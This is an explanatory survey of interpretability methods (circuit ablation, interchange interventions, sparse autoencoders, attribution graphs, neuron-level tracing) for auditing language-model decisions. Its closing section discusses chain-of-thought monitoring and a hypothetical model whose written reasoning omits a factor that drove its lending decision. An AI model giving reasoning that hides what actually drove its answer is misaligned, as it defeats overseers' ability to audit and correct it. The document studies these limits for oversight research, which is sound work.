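Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. They ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's activations with its average over sentences with three different names, such as one in which a third person gives the drink. Averages from the original sentences would have kept the information that one name is repeated. The model kept 87% of its score. However, a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's score, so they couldn't tell from this test which heads belonged.

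A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both scores should fall by about the same amount. They did when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets, it found some where the scores differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. In those cases, something outside the circuit was evidently contributing. The account also leaves out the MLPs. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of those together made the model unable to do the task.

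The procedure correctly predicted a weakness. If the model discards repeated names, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary before John gives the drink, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John. They acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

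### Many circuits for one task

Later work has challenged the idea that this is the only circuit for the task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for sets of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, about 4% of the combined total. Each chose the right name every time. They also found a set of only three connections, and when they banned any one of the three, they could still find other sets that worked well.

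Chen and colleagues argue that backup heads can't explain this. Backup heads stay mostly inactive until something else fails, whereas these sets, in their view, coexist in the model's normal operation. That claim seems stronger than the evidence. The intact model may not rely on a set of connections just because that set can do the task alone, and zeroing everything else puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. The two sets also aren't simply spare copies of each other. When the researchers removed the first set, nearly 1,200 of the second's connections remained, but the model chose the right name only 46% of the time.

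The choice of connections still matters. Khadka trained a program to find circuits in the same model and compared them with random sets of connections of the same size on seven behaviours that the program hadn't seen in training. The random sets reproduced none of them. A circuit that reproduces a behaviour is therefore evidence that its connections can support that behaviour, but other sets may support it too.

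A circuit found for a task can also fail to show how the model made a single decision. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average their scores over all the examples of a task and return one circuit. This averaging hides any differences in how the model handles different sentences. An auditor who wants to trace one answer would need to repeat the key patches on that input.

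### Testing for a stated procedure

Finding which components affect a model's output does not show what they compute. To test for a procedure, a researcher writes it down with its intermediate variables and predicts what should happen if one of them changes. For the calculation (3 + 4) × 2, one procedure is to compute S = 3 + 4 and then S × 2. If the model follows this procedure, some part of its activations should hold the value of S.

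The researcher then runs the model on another calculation, such as (2 + 4) × 5, and copies the activation that is thought to hold its sum, 6, into the run on (3 + 4) × 2. This is called an interchange intervention. If the model follows the procedure, it should output 12, because it would multiply the new sum by the original 2.

| Answer after the swap | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 12 | The activation held the first calculation's sum, as the procedure predicts |
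| 30 | It held the other calculation's final answer |
| 35 | It held the multiplier, 5 |
| 14 | It held nothing that affects the answer, or a backup restored the original |

The second calculation needs a different multiplier because with (2 + 4) × 2, the output would be 12 whether the activation held the sum or the final answer. Even with a different multiplier, an output of 12 doesn't prove that the model has already done the addition. The activation could hold 2 and 4 separately, with a later layer adding them. To rule this out, the researcher would also have to swap one of the two numbers on its own.

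A procedure is a causal abstraction of a network if such predictions hold for every intervention in an agreed set. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the procedure. The mapping τ translates the network's states into values of the procedure's variables, and ω translates each intervention i on the network into one on the procedure. Applying i to the network and translating the resulting state with τ must give the same values as applying ω(i) to the procedure.

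Exact agreement is rare, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network's output matches the procedure's / all swaps tested

If 90 of 100 swaps give the predicted answer, the IIA is 90%. This number doesn't show whether the ten failures are scattered or all involve, say, sums above 20. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore searches for groups of inputs on which the procedure always holds. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) instead criticizes IIA for comparing only final outputs and leaving out the procedure's variables and the links between them.

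*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes causal scrubbing as replacing activations with ones from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps shouldn't change the model's answer. Suppose the hypothesis is that the activation holds only the sum in parentheses. The activation from (1 + 6) × 9 should then work in (3 + 4) × 2, since both sums are 7, and the model should still answer 14. A different answer would show that the activation also carries something the hypothesis left out.

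### How a model works out six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, applied interchange interventions to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier research found that models represent months in a circle, so the model might have been moving six places around it, or it might have been adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February.

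The team used distributed alignment search, which trains a matrix R to pick out a few directions that carry a variable. The columns of R are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. If h_o is the activation on the original question and h_c the one on the other question, the swap is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Rᵀh measures the activation along the chosen directions. The formula replaces these measurements with those from the other question and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

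Just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could swap the month or the number of months separately, with an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the month was about 80 points lower, but they could swap the result almost perfectly. Together, these tests show where the model combines the two inputs, which a single swap can't show.

To identify the operation, the researchers copied internal states between addition problems and questions about months. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14. In these month-to-addition cases, the model gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never named a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, even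 though the answer to both is September. The circle can't explain this difference.

The method also located the faulty step in some wrong answers. The model sometimes failed on questions such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 (20 + 10). When the researchers patched internal states from these failed questions into addition problems, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time. So the model had evidently added correctly in many of these questions but converted the sum into the wrong month.

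### Patches that open an unused route

Distributed alignment search can find directions that change the answer for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching part of an activation can work through a dormant pathway, one that the model doesn't use for the feature being studied. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 for Illinois and 1 for Texas, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, but if it rose, a later layer would push the answer towards "Austin".

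The Chicago sentence therefore gives (−1, 0) and the Dallas sentence (1, 0). If R is the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), the measurements along R are −0.71 and 0.71. The swap adds the difference, 1.41, along R and turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number has risen, so the model answers "Austin", as predicted. But neither original sentence used the second number, which is 0 in both. Replacing both numbers would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged, so comparing a partial patch with a full one can reveal this problem.

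Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that such explanations still let people predict and control the model, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). That is a good defence if the aim is to control the model, but a weaker one if the aim is to trace a decision, because an auditor wants to know which route the model used before anyone changed its internal states.

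### Several procedures in the same network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether perfect scores identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is, and return true in either case.

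The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, which had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average. They also started from two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network that matched. Both procedures fitted with an IIA of 100%, in 159 different ways in total.

When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number but still left many. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may not be representative of language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear at larger scale should show why. The toy task has only four combinations of inputs, so it offers little evidence for telling explanations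 apart. Language models take a much greater variety of inputs, which might rule out many rival procedures, but only if researchers test the procedures on those inputs.

Choosing the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour doesn't always show which components can cause it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which components A and B each copy the input to the output, and either is enough. The circuits with only A and only B reproduce the behaviour equally well and are equally small. But forcing either component on while the input is off turns the output on, which a circuit without that component can't explain. Interventions on single components therefore identify the circuit with both.

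### Mappings that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raised a more basic objection. Distributed alignment search uses a linear mapping between activations and variables, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, any procedure for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof makes four further assumptions:

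- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the procedure's steps in order.

The calculation (3 + 4) × 2 shows roughly why this works. The activation contains enough information to recover the numbers 3, 4 and 2. A sufficiently complex mapping can use them to identify the calculation, compute that changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer to 12, and insert an activation that makes the network output 12. The swap succeeds even if the network never adds anything, because the mapping does the arithmetic.

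The experiments went beyond the proof by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the task that Wang and colleagues had studied. Their procedure had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a complex non-linear mapping, they reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models with random weights. A linear mapping came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and its IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

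Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and still find the unrestricted definition useful, because it specifies when one can control a network in terms of a procedure. However, they want to limit which mappings count. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs, and that a mapping unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to do that.

Researchers usually restrict the mapping to be linear. A linear mapping can't do much computation of its own, and later layers can probably read linearly encoded information fairly easily. Linear mappings are also often sufficient. Geiger and colleagues report that in one small network that compared pairs of objects, no groups of neurons matched the hypothesised variables, but rotating the activation space was enough to reveal them. However, a linear mapping will miss any variable that a model encodes non-linearly,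 and Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled way to decide how much more complexity to allow. They also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so restricting a mapping to be linear doesn't guarantee that it adds no computation of its own.

A second restriction is that the mapping must work on inputs unlike those used to find it. The non-linear mappings worked on new sentences containing names seen in training, but the IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. Their results also suggest searching for the same procedure in a copy of the network with random weights, as a simple control. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is little evidence of what the model learned.

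The procedure should also predict results that played no part in the search. Feucht and colleagues' patches between addition and months meet this condition, because the researchers trained the directions for each task separately and did not reward them for making "6 + 8 =" lead to "February".

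## Mapping the route from prompt to answer

An interchange intervention tests a procedure that somebody has already written down. Path patching doesn't need one, but it follows connections between whole attention heads and MLPs, each of which can do many unrelated jobs. An auditor who faces an unfamiliar decision often has no procedure in mind and needs finer detail. Attribution graphs are meant to provide that detail by mapping how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the output. Researchers first have to choose the units that will appear in the graph, and this choice affects which steps anyone can find.

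### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are the obvious units, but many of them seem to respond to several unrelated things. Most researchers therefore turned to learned dictionaries of features, and the standard tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

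ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f has one entry per feature, usually many more entries than h has, and each entry is that feature's strength. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, each with a length of 1. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which drives most entries of f to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term rewards features that people can understand. Researchers hope that a dictionary that uses few features at a time will contain understandable ones, and it often does.

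But the objective can also favour features that hide a step. In the toy model that stored three features in two neurons, the activation for "Texas" and "capital city" together was (0.5, 0.87). An SAE could represent this as one unit of Texas plus one unit of capital, a total strength of 2. If its dictionary has a spare entry, the SAE could also learn (0.5, 0.87) as a feature for "capital of Texas" and use one unit of that. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty because its total strength is only 1. An auditor using this dictionary would see a single feature where the model had combined two.

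Some features turn out to be too specific, a problem known as feature splitting. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, which can leave the general feature representing "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

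Researchers name the features in the dictionary themselves, after reading the texts on which each feature is most active. They may also look at which output tokens a feature promotes and which other features it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues got names wrong even in arithmetic, where they could check a feature against every two-digit sum. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect telling apart dozens of slightly different kinds of refusal to be much harder.

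Training the same SAE twice doesn't give the same dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights between runs, and found that the runs shared about 30% of their features. Two auditors who each trained a dictionary could therefore map the same decision with largely different features, and both maps might pass a causal test.

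### From dictionaries to a replacement model

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point, but it doesn't show how the MLP between two such points works. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output using only a few active features, so a researcher can put it in the MLP's place.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths there are

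a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output ŷ_ℓ and the real MLP output at every layer, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active, and an error of 11.5%.

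Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. In the 18-layer case, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, the team kept only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of the harder prompts is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

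### Building a graph for one prompt

For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement model to each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which are the weights each head uses to combine information from different positions, and its layer normalisation scaling factors. They freeze both at their recorded values. They also record the gap between each real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as an error term. The adjusted model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

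This exact match is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. What the adjustment does provide is simplicity. With attention and scaling frozen and the MLPs replaced, each feature affects later ones by simple multiplication and addition. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

effect = a_s × w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the strength of s, and the weight w_{s→t} adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through the frozen heads. If the effects on t add up to more than the threshold, their sum is t's strength. The graph has a node for each active feature, each token in the prompt, each error term and each likely output token, and the effects are the connections between them.

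Suppose that in the Dallas sentence, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives the following (with invented numbers):

| Source | Strength × weight | Effect on "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas feature | 2 × 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Houston feature | 1 × (−0.5) | −0.5 |
| Error term | | 0.7 |
| Total | | 4.0 |

The Dallas feature has a direct effect of only 0.6, but it may also act through the Texas feature. To measure both, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs and convert each node's incoming effects into shares that add up to one. The effects in the table have a total size of 5.0, so the Texas feature has a share of 40% and the Dallas feature 12%. If the Dallas feature also supplies 60% of the input to the Texas feature and has no other route, its influence is 0.12 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.36. For the whole graph,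 the calculation is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A contains the direct shares, A² the routes with two steps, and so on.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program uses the influence scores to remove the nodes and connections that have little effect on the output. The default setting cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

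Researchers then group similar features by hand. One prompt introduced the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and had the model complete its acronym as "NDAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding in different contexts or to different capitalisation. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the team treated the three as one group. They tried several ways of automating the grouping, but none was good enough, so the diagrams in their papers depend on human judgement.

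### Testing the graph on the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, so its connections are hypotheses about the original model. To test a connection, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They usually suppress the features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. They choose the labels and groups before they see the results.

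Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. The researchers apply each change across a range of layers and don't let the model respond until the end of that range. Lindsey and colleagues note that effects on features inside the range are therefore bound to match the graph's direct connections. They rely most on changes in the model's output, which this problem doesn't affect. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. Driving a feature negative is also a stronger change than switching it off, so the result shows that the model responds to the feature, but not how much the feature's normal activity contributed.

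In more systematic checks, the team found that, across pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. They also made the same small change in the adjusted replacement model and in the original, and the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew from layer to layer, so a single connection between nearby layers deserves more trust than a long chain.

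Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers call them a biased sample. Even in these cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The Dallas sentence is one of the successes. The graph contained groups of features for Dallas, for Texas and for the word "capital", and others that promote naming a capital and saying "Austin". The Dallas group fed the Texas group, and the Texas and capital groups both led to "Austin", as expected if the model finds the state and then looks up its capital.

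The researchers largely confirmed this by suppressing the groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" group, the "say a capital" features weakened and the Texas features stayed largely the same. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

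Next, the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from the same sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for other places also produced the corresponding capitals, although the intervention had to be stronger for places that weren't US states. Those places may not fit as naturally into the route the model uses for states.

The two-step route is only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips the state. The Sacramento result suggests that the two-step route can determine the answer when the routes conflict, since the Dallas features were still active and any shortcut would have favoured "Austin". But the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, so we can't tell from this result how much each route contributed to the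 original answer.

### A diagnosis the model doesn't name

In the medical case, the unstated step is a judgement and not just a fact. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The question was which one other symptom to check for. The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia.

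The graph showed features for the patient's situation feeding into a group of preeclampsia features, which fed into features for other symptoms of preeclampsia, including the two likely answers. Pregnancy was by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia group, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. A second group represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which could also explain the pain. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about a common symptom of the gallbladder disorders, decreased appetite.

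A doctor could use this trace because it shows the leading diagnosis, the main alternative, and how the evidence ranks. The doctor could then object, for instance, that the model gave too little weight to the liver results. The model's switch to answering "decreased appetite" is also good evidence that the preeclampsia features caused the original answer.

The route was less clear for other medical prompts. One described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model chose to ask about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the ankle and breathing symptoms, as they should. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also promoted "chest pain" and received only weak input from any listed symptom. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell the two conditions apart. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't determine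 from the graph whether the model had compared the conditions or had merely associated chest pain with heart trouble. They also found that the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is attention. A graph shows what information a head moved from one token to another, but because the attention patterns are frozen, it can't show why the head attended there. Sometimes that reason is the entire explanation. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output. It doesn't show that heads attend to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Older methods could find this step, so Ameisen and colleagues consider the failure something of a regression.

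The problem is more serious for multiple-choice questions. When Haiku had to choose the year in which World War II ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter B appearing in front of one of the options, but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers investigated further and found three features that seemed to mark correct options, and interventions confirmed that these mattered. They could only guess at the rest. This would frustrate an auditor, because many automated decisions are choices between listed options.

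One could extend the graphs by explaining each attention score in terms of pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. The number of pairs makes this difficult. With 100 active features at each position, a single score involves 10,000 feature pairs, and a model computes a score for every head and every pair of positions.

The graph also omits inactive features, though a decision can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. If the model has little information about a person but the name is familiar, the "can't answer" features may be suppressed and the model may make something up. To explain the made-up answer, a researcher has to know why those features were off, but the graph doesn't contain them. Lindsey and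 colleagues found them by comparing questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin".

Error terms can hide the start of a route. They affect later nodes but have no causes of their own, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. In one case, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't find what triggered the refusal. Such prompts differ from most of the transcoder's training text, and a safety auditor would especially want to trace them.

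The cross-layer design can remove steps from the traced route. It shortens the average route from prompt to output to 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that each cover one layer. On a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, the single-layer version showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features at the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But in the longer version, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each other. If the original model does the same, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

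### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Several of these problems come from the transcoder, so one alternative is to trace circuits without it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Their approach needs no extra training and has no error terms, because neurons are already part of the model.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues argue that this was partly because researchers had used the MLP's compressed output instead of the longer list of neurons inside it. Switching to the neurons made circuits about a hundred times smaller. The other improvement was a better way of scoring each neuron. They replace the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that agree with the model on the given input, and then compute

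score = (activation − activation on a contrasting input) × gradient

A single backward pass gives the scores for all neurons, while the integrated gradients they compared it with took ten.

They tested this on grammar, such as whether the model correctly prefers "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They kept only the highest-scoring neurons and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference, and without those neurons the rest of the model had almost none. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller for the same performance. The task is narrow, and the neurons alone don't form a graph. When connections were also removed, the circuit needed about 100,000 connections to keep over 80% of the preference.

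The team then repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same model. Their method identified 257 neurons that contributed noticeably to the answer. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.

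A different model and different units led to the same groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found, which is encouraging. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers knew those groups when they chose the 23 neurons, and the diagram leaves out the other 234. The labels are also loose. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'".

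A test on 50 questions about state capitals is more convincing. Changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most questions, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had apparently found the state but no longer went on to name its capital. A single neuron can therefore control a recognisable step across many questions.

Tracing neurons doesn't solve the attention problem, since Arora and colleagues freeze the attention patterns too. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that they need better ways to group and describe the neurons.

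### Models trained to have few connections

Researchers can also train a model so that there is less to trace. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published results on weight-sparse transformers, which they trained with most weights fixed at zero so that each neuron has only a few connections. For simple tasks, mostly in Python code, the team pruned each model down to the parts it needed. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

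In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP has one neuron that is active on any quotation mark and another whose sign depends on whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. Unlike attribution graphs, this trace shows why the head attends to the opening mark.

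Making a model's weights sparser makes its circuits easier to understand, but a sparser model of the same size is worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than the billions in Llama 3.1 8B. They reported early results on using sparse models to explain existing ones. For now, like scorecards in lending, weight-sparse models help mainly where one is free to choose a simpler model.

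### The dispute over legible neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revived the question of whether researchers need learned dictionaries at all. Cammarata argued that most neurons are legible and that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of that evidence.

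The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers at the time thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron takes that combination of neurons as input. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After standard improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret.

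Cammarata's preliminary estimate for language models comes from Qwen3-32B and treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to how neurons develop during training. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who hadn't seen it develop. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and cautions that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

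The reaction was divided. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Nanda's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

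Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Researchers can know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little of how they work together. Even along a single route, the uncertainty compounds. If a route passes through five neurons and each independently has a 90% chance of having one clear function, the chance that all five do is only about 59%.

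Goodfire published more detailed evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the experts, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire on a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

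That answers part of Potts's objection, since descriptions that predict activity are more than hunches. But telling a neuron's preferred passages from random ones is a fairly easy test, and a description such as "Colorado" could pass it while missing cases that matter. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that has a rare second use for tornadoes. If the audited decision involved that second use, the usual description would mislead the auditor.

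Some neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts make more sense when one looks at what they add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. A model could therefore use many readable neurons to look up the capital of Texas without storing the fact in any single place.

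The number of neurons may be a bigger obstacle to tracing a decision than working out what each one means. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which supports the view that larger models are sparser. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a clear description, an auditor would have to follow more of them in the larger model.

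## Comparing written reasoning with internal computation

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before or alongside the answer. Anyone who can see this text can read it without special tools, whereas following thousands of neurons per token requires access to the model's weights and a great deal of work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes such readable reasoning as a unique opportunity for safety, because overseers can search it for an intention to misbehave. The paper also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

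Unlike an attribution graph, a chain of thought can cover a long answer from start to finish and is already in sentences. But the model produces this text the same way it produces any other text, so an auditor has to treat it as evidence about the computation and check it.

### Logic, influence and disclosure

When people call a chain of thought faithful, they may mean that it reads as a logical argument, that it influences the answer, or that it mentions whatever influenced the answer. A chain of thought can have some of these properties without the others.

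Suppose a bank asks a model whether to lend to an applicant, and the file includes the applicant's district. The model writes that the applicant's low income and missed payment together make the loan too risky. This is a logical argument for refusing. If the bank deletes the missed payment from the model's written reasoning and the model then approves the loan, the reasoning also influenced the answer. But the model might also have approved the loan if the applicant had lived in a wealthier district, even though its reasoning never mentions the district. In that case, an auditor who relied on the written reasoning would wrongly conclude that the district played no part.

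A person or a second language model can check the logic of written reasoning by judging whether each step follows from the ones before. This check doesn't show whether the original model used those steps to reach its decision.

Researchers check whether written reasoning influences a model's answer by changing the text and letting the model answer again. The original text might be, for example, "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin." *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) describes several such tests.

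| Change to the reasoning | Sign that the text influences the answer |
|---|---|
| Cut it off early and ask for the answer at once | The model gives a different answer |
| Replace "Texas" with "Oklahoma" in the first sentence and let the model continue | The model answers "Oklahoma City" |
| Reword both sentences | The answer stays the same, so the wording itself probably doesn't matter |
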